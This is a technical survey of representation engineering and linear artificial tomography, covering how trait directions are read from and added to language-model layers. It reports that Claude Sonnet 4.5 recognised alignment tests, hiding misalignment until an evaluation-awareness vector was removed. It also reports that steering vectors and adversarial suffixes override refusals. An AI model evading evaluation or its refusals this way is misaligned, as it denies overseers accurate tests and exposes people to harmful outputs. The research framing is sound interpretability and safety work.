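# Representation engineering and linear artificial tomography: reading and steering traits across the layers of a language model

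## Layers, directions and the claims of representation engineering

Representation engineering is a set of methods for finding how a language model represents a high-level trait, such as honesty or harmfulness, and for changing the model's behaviour by altering that representation. The name comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University. The methods require access to a model's internals, so most published work uses models with public weights, such as Meta's LLaMA-2. The simplest methods involve no retraining. A researcher records some of the model's internal vectors while it processes text, derives a new vector from them and adds it back in. Published methods differ on whether to add it at one point in the model or at many.

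### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates those vectors in a series of steps called layers. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, the model in many of the 2023 experiments, has 40 layers, and each of its vectors is a list of 5,120 numbers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, or an activation in many papers. Running a 100-token prompt through the model once, which is called a forward pass, therefore produces 4,000 hidden states.

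Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and bring information from earlier positions to the current one. The second is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update, and the model adds it to what was already there:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ₊₁

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, and uₗ₊₁ is the total update from the next layer. The running sum is the residual stream. The model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

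This additive design makes steering easy. A vector added after layer 15 stays in the sum and reaches every later layer, unless later updates cancel it. Later layers also compute their updates from the altered sum, so the effect can grow or change in kind.

### Directions and dot products

A direction is a vector v in the same space as the hidden states, along which a trait is taken to vary. To score a hidden state against it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the dot product:

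h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

If v has length 1, the score is the distance that h extends along v. For example, in a space with two dimensions, a hidden state h = (2, 1) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. This number means little until it is compared with the scores of other texts.

Single-layer steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at one layer:

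h′ = h + αv

α is the steering coefficient, and a negative α pushes the hidden state away from the trait. With α = 3, the toy hidden state becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its score rises from 2 to 5. In general, the score rises by α times the squared length of v, and the part of the hidden state at right angles to v does not change.

This follows from arithmetic, but it guarantees only that the score changes. The model's text may not change, because a direction can track a trait without influencing which words the model produces. Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading a trait may not work for controlling it.

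Representation engineering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions, or nearly so. The classic example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis (some features are linear) from a strong one (all are) and find much better support for the weak one. One of their counterexamples, the supposedly highly non-linear internal board state of a game-playing model, no longer looks convincing. In the best-known case, a model trained on Othello, Neel Nanda and others recovered the board with linear methods by coding each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

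A more practical worry is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Directions for different features would then overlap, and steering along one would also affect other features.

### Three neighbouring methods

Activation addition (ActAdd), which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the simplest method related to representation engineering. The user picks two opposed prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", runs both through the model and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer to get a steering vector. The user then adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer while the model continues a new text. Because the vector comes from a single pair of prompts, it also includes any accidental difference between them.

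Contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Nina Rimsky and colleagues, deals with that by averaging. They took hundreds of multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each question they recorded the hidden state at the answer letter, once with the letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other. They then subtracted the average hidden state without the behaviour from the average with it, which gives a vector called a difference in means. They added this vector to the hidden states at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt.

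For inference-time intervention, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. They ranked the heads by their classifiers' accuracy and, as the model generated text, shifted the outputs of only the top few dozen along a "truthful" direction. Those heads sit in different layers, so the method is a multi-layer intervention, although people seldom describe it that way.

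### What the 2023 paper claimed

Zou and colleagues' first claim is that the unit of analysis should be representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than single neurons or circuits.

Their second claim is that one can both read and control traits at this level. For reading they introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT), which elicits a trait, collects hidden states and fits a direction at each layer. For control they used the resulting vectors, contrast vectors computed afresh for each input, and LoRRA, which trains small changes to the weights. Reading and control support each other, because predicting honesty from a direction shows only a correlation, and an intervention is needed to show that the direction has any causal role.

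The third claim, that representation engineering already helps with safety problems, rests on many demonstrations. One tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With an adversarial suffix attached, the chatbot Vicuna-13B refused only 16% of harmful instructions. A reading vector still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, so the hidden states contained this information even when the model complied. Amplifying activity along the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 83%, but reduced the share of harmless instructions that the model followed from 98% to 92%.

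Another test had better controls. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a "memorisation" vector cut that to 48% or 38%, depending on the texts used to derive the vector, while a vector with the same entries in shuffled order left it at 85% or more. Accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only slightly, from 97.2% to 96.2%. So the effect depended on the vector's particular direction, not on disturbing the model in general.

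In the most striking result, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat refused every one of 500 harmful requests, but complied with them all when a happiness vector was added. This is a safety concern because anyone with the model's weights can do the same.

### Top-down against bottom-up

Zou and colleagues call their approach top-down and contrast it with mechanistic interpretability, which they class as bottom-up. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines mechanistic interpretability in the usual way, as reverse engineering what a network computes into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. The result is typically a circuit, a small set of connected neurons or attention heads that together perform one task.

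The contrast comes from neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two views of the brain in 2021. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from connections between individual neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, it results from activity across whole populations of neurons, which researchers can study as movement through a space without tracking each neuron. Zou and colleagues hold that the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but had limited success with complex ones, and they expect the same for artificial networks. They also point out that some networks lose little performance when researchers delete entire layers, which they call incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. That conclusion is too strong, because a circuit can include backups. Redundancy makes circuits laborious to trace, but it doesn't show that there are none.

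Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) broadened the attack in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. (Dan Hendrycks is also the last-named author of the 2023 paper, so he is defending his own approach.) They argue mainly that a modern model, whose weights fill terabytes, can't be compressed into an explanation that fits in a person's head without losing the edge cases, where the danger often lies. They also list disappointments, ending with sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting hidden states into separately interpretable features. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

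The list is less damning than it looks because it includes saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter to a network's output. The 2023 paper treated those as a separate field from mechanistic interpretability. The compression argument also applies at least as strongly to directions as to circuits, because one honesty vector is a far shorter summary of a model than any circuit diagram. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best reply is that a vector, unlike a circuit, only has to work and doesn't have to explain. That is fair for engineering purposes, but it means giving up the claim to understanding.

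Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the full programme by arguing that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, while knowledge of why a method works carries over to future models, which will differ from present ones. In 2022 the circuit for one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads. Gao reports that his group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, though in new models trained to be sparse, which are easier to explain than existing ones. He grants that every technique still scores zero on the strictest available metrics.

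The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts takes a middle position. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. But he conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story to offer on safety.

In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misalignment rate of zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted an "evaluation awareness" steering vector, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had therefore succeeded with a tool from representation engineering. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since dropped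 complete reverse engineering as its goal and advises trying the simplest methods first, including steering and linear classifiers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from full decomposition towards work that should affect safety within 18 months and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

Whether circuits are a dead end is still an open question. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the field's founding evidence for superposition. His preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers have one less reason to study populations of neurons instead of individual ones.

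Representation engineering and circuit research disagree less about directions than the polemics suggest. As *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts, the first of the three claims in *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that launched circuit research, was that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions. The two camps disagree about whether one must also trace the weights that produce and use a direction. Steering doesn't require this tracing, but without it users have no way to know in advance which layers to steer, so they choose them by trial and error.

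### Two senses of the term

In the narrow sense, "representation engineering" means the 2023 programme of Zou and colleagues. They distinguished it from activation engineering, the practice of adding vectors to a frozen model, because they wanted to read representations as well as control them, and because they also tuned weights.

Later usage has mostly dropped that distinction. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, apply the term to any technique that manipulates a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. Their survey draws on more than 130 papers and covers ActAdd, inference-time intervention and nearly everything else called "activation steering". Their definition excludes studies that only read a trait, although reading was half of the original programme.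 Bartoszcze and colleagues include both reading and control.

Wehner and colleagues find that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, with little harm to general ability. Their finding covers a very mixed set of methods, so it is weak evidence about LAT vectors in particular, and even weaker evidence about LAT vectors at several layers.

### Counting layers and counting directions

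How many layers a method changes and how many directions it uses within a layer are separate matters, and discussions of "multi-dimensional" or "multi-vector" steering often run them together. All four combinations exist:

| | One direction within a layer | Several directions within a layer |
|---|---|---|
| **One layer changed** | ActAdd; CAA | An honesty vector and a happiness vector, both added at layer 15 |
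| **Several layers changed** | LAT vectors for honesty, one at each of layers 15 to 25 | Inference-time intervention, where a layer has several chosen heads |

For plain addition, the number of directions used within a layer makes no difference, because adding α₁v₁ and α₂v₂ at the same place is the same as adding the single vector w = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂. The same is true of inference-time intervention, which adds fixed shifts to several heads in a layer. Those shifts pass through a fixed matrix and reach the residual stream as one fixed vector. The number of directions does matter for reading a trait, since two directions give two scores, and for operations that depend on the hidden state h, such as removing the part of h that lies along a given set of directions.

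Additions at different layers do not reduce to a single vector in this way. Between layers 15 and 16, the model computes a new update from a hidden state already changed by the first addition, and in general no single vector added at either layer reproduces the combined effect on every input.

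## How linear artificial tomography finds a direction for a trait

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) produces one vector for each layer, usually from fewer than 130 pairs of short texts. Honesty vectors found this way can then be added at layers 15 to 25. Zou and colleagues modelled LAT's three steps on brain imaging. Wehner and colleagues class such methods as "input reading", because the direction comes from how a model processes chosen inputs. The main alternative is to adjust a vector repeatedly until the model's outputs improve.

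### Stimuli and templates

Each input to LAT consists of a stimulus, such as a question with an answer, and a template that surrounds it. The template depends on whether the trait is a concept or a function. Concepts, such as truthfulness, happiness or risk, are things a model can assess in a text, while functions, such as being honest or seeking power, are things it does.

A concept template is a prompt that elicits a judgement from the model. The truthfulness template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The next token would be the model's judgement, so the hidden state at that point should contain whatever the model has computed about the answer's truth. The stimuli include both true and false answers so that they vary in truthfulness.

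A function template keeps the text fixed and changes the instruction. For honesty, Zou and colleagues create the experimental prompt by telling a chat model "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and supplying a true statement as its reply. The reference prompt uses the same statement but replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person" in the instruction. For power-seeking, the instructions contrast "an ambitious, power-seeking" person with "a docile, power-aversive" one.

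Truthfulness and honesty are different traits. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model states what it takes to be true. A model that repeats a misconception it has learned is honest but not truthful. Both prompts in the honesty template tell the model to play a part, so the resulting direction separates instructions to act honestly from instructions to act dishonestly. Further tests are needed to show whether it also tracks lies the model tells without being instructed to.

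The method's accuracy depends on the template. Zou and colleagues tested this with pairs of everyday scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, one more pleasant than the other. Their template asked LLaMA-2-13B-Chat to consider the happiness in each scenario. When they used the scenarios alone, accuracy at picking the more pleasant one dropped sharply. This is probably because the last hidden state of a bare scenario mostly serves to predict how the text continues, and judging how pleasant the scenario is helps little with that. With a template, the stimuli can be ordinary, and both unlabelled datasets and examples generated by the model worked.

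### Which token to read

Since every token has its own hidden state, LAT has to select among the token positions. For a concept there are two natural choices. One is the word in the template that names the concept, which may span several tokens ("truth", "ful", "ness"). The other is the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. Zou and colleagues use the last token by default. At a given layer, the collected activity for a concept c is

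A_c = { Rep(M, T_c(sᵢ))[−1] : sᵢ ∈ S }

where S is the set of stimuli, T_c(sᵢ) is a stimulus placed in the template, Rep(M, x) is the list of hidden states that model M produces for input x, and [−1] selects the last position. Fifty stimuli therefore give fifty vectors per layer.

For a function, LAT reads every token of the reply, because the model has to carry out the function each time it produces a token. The formula is

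A_f^± = { Rep(M, T_f^±(qᵢ, aᵢᵏ))[−1] : (qᵢ, aᵢ) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |aᵢ| }

Here qᵢ is an instruction, aᵢ is the reply, and aᵢᵏ is the reply cut off after its k-th token. The plus sign marks the experimental prompt and the minus sign the reference prompt. A 12-token reply gives 12 hidden states under each prompt, and these pair up one to one because the reply so far is the same in both runs.

The default position for concepts is reasonable but not always the best. On the happiness task, accuracy was high in the middle and later layers at the last token, and in the middle layers at the token "happiness". The two positions differed more when Zou and colleagues added a misleading hint to the prompt, in which the user guesses at an answer and then asks for the model's view. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 71.7% at the last token, but only from 78.6% to 76.9% at "happiness". On TruthfulQA,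 a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 49.7% to 37.8% at the last token but stayed close to 57% at "truth". Perhaps the last position mixes the model's judgement with what it is about to say, including any deference to the user. But with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on the science questions of the ARC benchmark, accuracy fell more at "ness" than at the last token. It therefore makes sense to test several positions when leading prompts are expected.

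### From hidden states to a reading vector

The last step turns the collected vectors into one direction. With principal component analysis (PCA), the usual choice, the procedure at each layer is as follows:

1. Arrange the hidden states in pairs. For a function, a pair consists of the same reply token under the two prompts. For a concept, it consists of two different stimuli, and random pairs are often good enough.
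2. Subtract one member of each pair from the other.
3. Divide each difference by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
4. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first component, which is the reading vector v.
5. Choose between v and −v, so that a higher score means more of the trait.
6. Score a new input by normalising its hidden state in the same way as the training data and taking the dot product with v.

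Subtraction removes whatever the members of a pair have in common, such as the template's wording. Normalisation stops a few very large differences from dominating the result, but it also gives small differences the same weight as large ones. A random pair may contain two true answers, and the difference between them then counts as much as the difference between a true answer and a false one. Zou and colleagues find that more contrast within pairs gives more consistent results. For the concept of power, they used scenarios ranked by degree, and pairs with a wide gap in rank gave directions that generalised better.

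PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It first centres the points by subtracting their average from each one. It then finds the unit vector whose dot products with the centred points have the greatest variance, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Researchers typically use 5 to 128 pairs. They fit a separate reading vector at each layer, so LLaMA-2-13B-Chat yields 40 vectors. This adds little work because the same forward passes supply the hidden states for all the layers. The fits are independent, so the vectors at layers 20 and 21, for example, may differ.

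### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states had only two dimensions and that four pairs gave these normalised differences:

(0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8)

The researcher subtracted the state without the trait from the state with it in the first and third pairs, and did the reverse in the other two. The four vectors average to zero, so centring does not change them. Their dot products with (1, 1)/√2 are all +0.99 or −0.99, which gives a variance of 0.98. Their dot products with (1, −1)/√2 are +0.14 or −0.14, which gives a variance of 0.02. PCA therefore returns (1, 1)/√2 as the first component, which is correct because the trait moves the hidden state in that direction on average.

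Now suppose the researcher subtracts in the same order every time. The differences become (0.8, 0.6) twice and (0.6, 0.8) twice, and their average is (0.7, 0.7). Centring removes this average and leaves (0.1, −0.1) twice and (−0.1, 0.1) twice. The only remaining variation is along (1, −1)/√2, so PCA returns that direction. It is at right angles to the trait, so states with and without the trait have the same average score on it. Better data would not help, because if all four differences were identical, centring would leave four zero vectors and there would be no first component.

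Let μ be the average difference, trait minus no trait, and Σ the covariance of the differences around μ. If every difference is taken in the same order, centring removes μ and PCA uses only Σ. Reversing a random half of the pairs makes the covariance, on average, Σ + μμᵀ. In the example, Σ contributes the 0.02 along (1, −1)/√2, and μμᵀ contributes 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 along (1, 1)/√2. PCA can therefore find the trait after reversal, provided that the consistent shift is larger than the largest inconsistent variation.

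Zou and colleagues handle this with a factor of (−1)ⁱ. For functions, the vectors that go into PCA are

(−1)ⁱ (A_f^+(i) − A_f^−(i))

so that every second difference changes sign. For concepts, random pairing has a similar effect because neither member of a pair always comes first. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. That study looked for the direction from slow to fast thinking in models that reason at length before answering. It used 4,000 pairs drawn from responses to mathematics problems, took the difference from slow to fast in one half and from fast to slow in the other, and ran PCA on the combined set.

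Another solution is to give PCA both orders of every pair. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, includes a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. Each pair then contributes half its difference once with each sign, so the two contributions balance exactly. The framework's other variant applies PCA to the plain differences, without reversing any of them. Its success depends on whether the PCA routine centres its input, as standard routines do.

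In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad describes this mistake in repeng, an open-source library for making steering vectors. Bamdad wanted a vector for oceans. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompt went through a list of unrelated words. The average difference was the ocean concept itself, and centring subtracted it. Only the variation among the unrelated words remained, so the library returned a direction that had almost nothing to do with oceans.

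### Where labels enter an unsupervised method

Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised, meaning it needs no labels such as "true" and "false" on the stimuli. In their view, this prevents annotators' biases from influencing the direction and might one day let the method extract knowledge that people don't have and so could not label.

However, labels are used at two later points. The first is in choosing the direction's sign. PCA yields a line, and v and −v describe it equally well. Zou and colleagues choose between them by comparing the scores with binary labels. One such rule, given in *EasySteer*, averages the scores of the positive and negative examples separately and reverses v if the negative average is higher. This takes only one bit of information per layer, but with the wrong sign, a lie detector flags true statements. If the sign is wrong at only some layers, scores summed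 over layers partly cancel.

The method also requires choosing a layer. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues fitted directions on three small sets of stimuli. For the first set, they chose the sign and the layer using 25 labelled ARC questions. For the second, they used five extra examples that the model had generated, and for the third, they reused the six examples on which they had fitted the direction. The choice of layer can matter a good deal. For LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and the six-example set, accuracy was 54.2% at the layer chosen on those six examples and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test itself.

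LAT also relies on human knowledge in less visible ways. The statements in the honesty experiment came from a dataset of true and false statements, and the researchers used only the true ones. With a function template, they also know which prompt asked for honesty. This knowledge settles the sign without further labels, but it is effectively a label itself. "Unsupervised" fairly describes how LAT fits the line for a concept from random pairs, but not the whole process of getting from a set of texts to a working honesty score.

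### Superficial features and small samples

PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, whether or not that variation reflects the trait. With a handful of examples and thousands of dimensions, a random sample can vary mainly in some superficial feature, which then becomes the first component. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of their runs on question-answering benchmarks may do much worse than the average they report. On TruthfulQA, the standard deviation across 15 runs was as high as 5.6 percentage points.

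PCA can return the wrong direction, and unlike an ordinary sampling error, this problem doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose that truth shifts the hidden state by 1 along one axis, and that the length of the answer, which is unrelated to truth, shifts it by 3 in either direction along another. Length then produces nine times as much variance as truth, so PCA returns the length axis, and more pairs make this outcome more certain. If the researcher instead uses labels and averages the differences between true and false answers, the truth component stays at 1 while the length component tends to cancel. The typical size of the length component is 3/√N for N pairs, which is 1.3 with 5 pairs, still larger than the truth component, and 0.27 with 128.

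The random order of subtraction may also cause some failures. If five pairs each contain one true and one false answer in random order, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five differences point the same way. When they do, centring removes the trait, as in the second case above. A four-to-one split is much less harmful because centring leaves 64% of the trait's contribution to the variance.

Function templates avoid part of the problem because both members of a pair contain the same reply, so its length and topic cancel out. But the two prompts always differ in wording as well as meaning. The wording difference is the same in every pair, so averaging over more pairs can't remove it.

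### Other ways to fit the direction

LAT's third step uses PCA by default, but Zou and colleagues allow any linear model. The most common alternative is the difference in means, which requires a label for every example. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established way to construct steering vectors. For the four pairs in the worked example, it gives (0.7, 0.7), the same direction as PCA on correctly ordered pairs, and its sign is not ambiguous.

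Pairing the examples doesn't change the mean-difference direction, because in a fully paired dataset the mean of the pair differences is the same vector as the difference between the two groups' means. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) nevertheless lists the two as separate methods.

Among vectors of length 1, this one gives the largest gap between the two classes' average scores. But if the scores also spread widely along it, the classes can still overlap, and another direction may separate them better. *Selective Steering* therefore goes too far in adding that this vector points where the two classes separate most. Linear discriminant analysis accounts for the spread by maximising the gap relative to it. Logistic regression is also optimised for separation, by training a classifier and using its weights as the direction.

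K-means clustering can also find a direction by splitting unlabelled hidden states into two groups and taking the difference between their centres. Recursive feature machines, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses alongside simpler methods, need labels. They train a non-linear predictor of the trait, compute how its output changes with the hidden state, and keep the main direction of those changes.

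#### Tests on one concept in 2023

Zou and colleagues compared five ways of fitting a direction on the happiness task. One of them, PCA, was run on the raw hidden states rather than on paired differences. They tested each direction in three ways. First, they measured how well it ranked scenarios. Second, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle, had the model continue each one with the direction added and again with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. Third, they removed the direction from the hidden states and measured how far accuracy fell.

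Logistic regression ranked scenarios best, but its direction had almost no effect on what the model wrote. The difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate" did well in the first two tests, but removing it did little harm. PCA and K-means had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall. These results cover only one concept in one model, but the result for logistic regression is a good reason not to choose a fitting method by classification accuracy if the direction is meant for steering.

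#### Im and Li's theorem and experiments

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, supply a theoretical argument for the difference in means. Let d be the difference between the hidden state with the trait and its partner without it. A steering vector v should carry the state without the trait as close as possible to its partner, so they minimise the expected squared error:

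E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero when v = μ, so the best single vector is the average difference. The proof holds for any distribution with finite means, but it concerns distances between hidden states. It doesn't show that the model's words change in the intended way or that the vector suits any particular input.

They also explain why a classifier can drift from this optimum. If its weights start at zero, the first training step moves them roughly along the difference in means, but later steps may move them away from that direction, especially with few examples.

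Im and Li then steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters at layer 13 and tested it on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. They chose the steering coefficient for each method using separate validation questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the steered model chose the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Difference in means | PCA of differences | Classifier |
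|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90 | 68 | 82 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 64 | 48 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth-seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 |

The difference in means ranks first in every row. Results were more mixed for open-ended answers, which GPT-4 rated for how well they showed the behaviour. On these answers, the difference in means had the largest effect for four behaviours and the classifier for three, including corrigibility, where the classifier's effect was more than three times that of the difference in means. PCA had almost no effect on any of the seven.

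These numbers are weaker evidence against LAT than they seem. Im and Li use their PCA column to represent the 2023 method, but their formula doesn't alternate the sign of the differences. They object that the first component is undefined when all the differences are identical. That is true when the differences are taken in a constant order, but if every second one is reversed, they lie at +d and −d, all the variance is along d, and PCA recovers the direction exactly. In Im and Li's plot of the corrigibility data, the two classes differ along a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector, which is what centring differences taken in a constant order would produce.

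The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length. The PCA vector has length 1, while the difference in means keeps its natural length, and both were multiplied by coefficients between 0.5 and 3, so the PCA vector could never shift a hidden state by more than 3 units. Im and Li attribute part of the classifier's weaker results to its much shorter vector. A fair test would reverse half the pairs and match the sizes of the shifts.

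#### Later evidence

LAT has done better in tests on image models. *SwordBench* (2026) compares methods for steering the representations of models such as SigLIP, which links images with text. LAT was the only method that consistently steered best on pictures with artificial watermarks, and PCA was the only one that did so on pictures with added noise or blur. Linear classifiers such as logistic regression and support vector machines were among the best at detecting concepts but struggled to steer perfectly, much as in the 2023 happiness test. LAT was weak on real, less tidy data, though, so its success may depend on a contrast as clear as the presence or absence of a watermark.

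How much the choice of method matters also depends on the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fitted directions on 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative examples, and measured how far apart the two classes lay along each direction. On datasets where steering worked well, both logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis found directions that clearly separated the classes. Across all 36 datasets, separation along the difference in means correlated closely with separation along the logistic regression direction, but not significantly with separation under linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis often finds a direction with less overlap even when the classes are heavily mixed, so good separation under that method alone is weak evidence that the difference in means also separates them.

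Averaging LAT's normalised differences, instead of applying PCA to them, has theoretical support. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2025) models differences between hidden states with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes unit vectors scattered around a central direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that direction is the average of the unit vectors, rescaled to length 1. If researchers know which member of each pair has the trait, averaging is simpler than PCA and removes the problems of order and sign. PCA still has the advantage when they don't have that information. PCA is also limited by its straight-line assumption, which *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) relaxes with a polynomial version of PCA that can follow curved paths.

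*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) points out that a difference in means combines several concepts in one direction. For example, if the honest replies in a dataset are also more polite than the dishonest ones, the average difference includes politeness too. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of this mixture but doesn't separate the two traits. Choosing pairs in which politeness does not vary with honesty avoids the problem.

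## Reading a trait from several layers

LAT fits one reading vector per layer, so in a model with 40 layers every token gets 40 scores for the same trait. Researchers either keep the score from one chosen layer, plot the scores from all layers, or add up the scores over a group of layers.

### Scans, sums and single layers

Let s(l, t) be the score at layer l and token t. A 40-token reply from a 40-layer model gives a grid of 1,600 scores. Zou and colleagues call a coloured picture of this grid a LAT scan. They published two scans of the chatbot Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, each covering the first 40 tokens of a reply. In one conversation, the model plays a student who admits to a teacher that they copied a friend's homework. In the other, it plays someone who has killed a person and tells the police that it was self-defence. The second scan shows much more dishonest activity, across many layers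 and tokens. However, the two examples were chosen, and they also differ in subject.

For their lie detector, Zou and colleagues collapsed the grid into one number per token. They took the middle 20 layers, where honesty readings were strongest, and computed

lie score(t) = −Σ s(l, t), summed over those 20 layers.

The minus sign is needed because the vectors point towards honesty. A plain sum gives the most influence to the layers whose scores vary most, so the layers count equally only if their scores vary by similar amounts.

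Zou and colleagues demonstrated the detector on individual conversations and left a comprehensive evaluation to later work. In one conversation, a student with a D- has thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks for the grade. The model answered truthfully, but it gave D a probability of only 39.8%, against 37.3% for C, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign of potential dishonesty. When they added an incentive to lie, the model claimed a B+ and the lie score rose.

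The lie detector's score also rose in places where nobody was lying, such as the phrase "say that I did better", which the model used while explaining why it would be honest. The immorality detector likewise responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both detectors respond to what a text is about as well as to what the model is doing, and adding more layers doesn't fix this if all the layers have the same problem.

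The 2023 accuracy figures for LAT come from single layers, not from scans or sums across layers. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues put each candidate answer into the truthfulness template, scored it at one layer chosen on validation examples, and picked the answer with the highest score. They also used a single layer for the other question-answering benchmarks. These are LAT's best-known results, and they don't show whether combining layers helps.

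### Accuracy in the 2023 tests

In the MC1 version of TruthfulQA, each question has several answers, only one of which is correct. The standard method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues added a second baseline, in which the model rates each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the percentage of questions that each method got right with LLaMA-2-Chat. The three LAT rows differ in the examples used to derive the direction.

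| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, ARC examples | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, generated examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, six sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

LAT beat the standard method in every case, by up to 40 points. Its lead over the rating method was large at 7B and moderate at 70B. At 13B the lead was small, and LAT did slightly worse than the rating method with the ARC examples.

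On five other benchmarks, LAT was compared with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes solved examples. LAT used the same number of examples to fit its direction, and labels were again used only to choose the layer and the sign. The averages below cover the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2.

| Benchmark | Few-shot, average | LAT, average | Few-shot, 70B | LAT, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
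| OpenbookQA | 48.4 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.9 | 68.7 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 79.9 |
| RACE | 49.5 | 60.3 | 52.4 | 72.1 |

LAT had the higher average score in every row, but it scored lower on CommonsenseQA with the 70B model and 0.3 points lower on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, with the 7B model. Its largest gain was almost 20 points, on RACE with the 70B model.

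Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method from Collin Burns and colleagues. CCS looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring logically consistent answers. Over six datasets, LAT averaged 82% and CCS 69%. The gap ranged from 2 points on QNLI to 29 on COPA, a test of cause and effect. The comparison used DeBERTa, an older type of model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from the original paper instead of rerunning the method.

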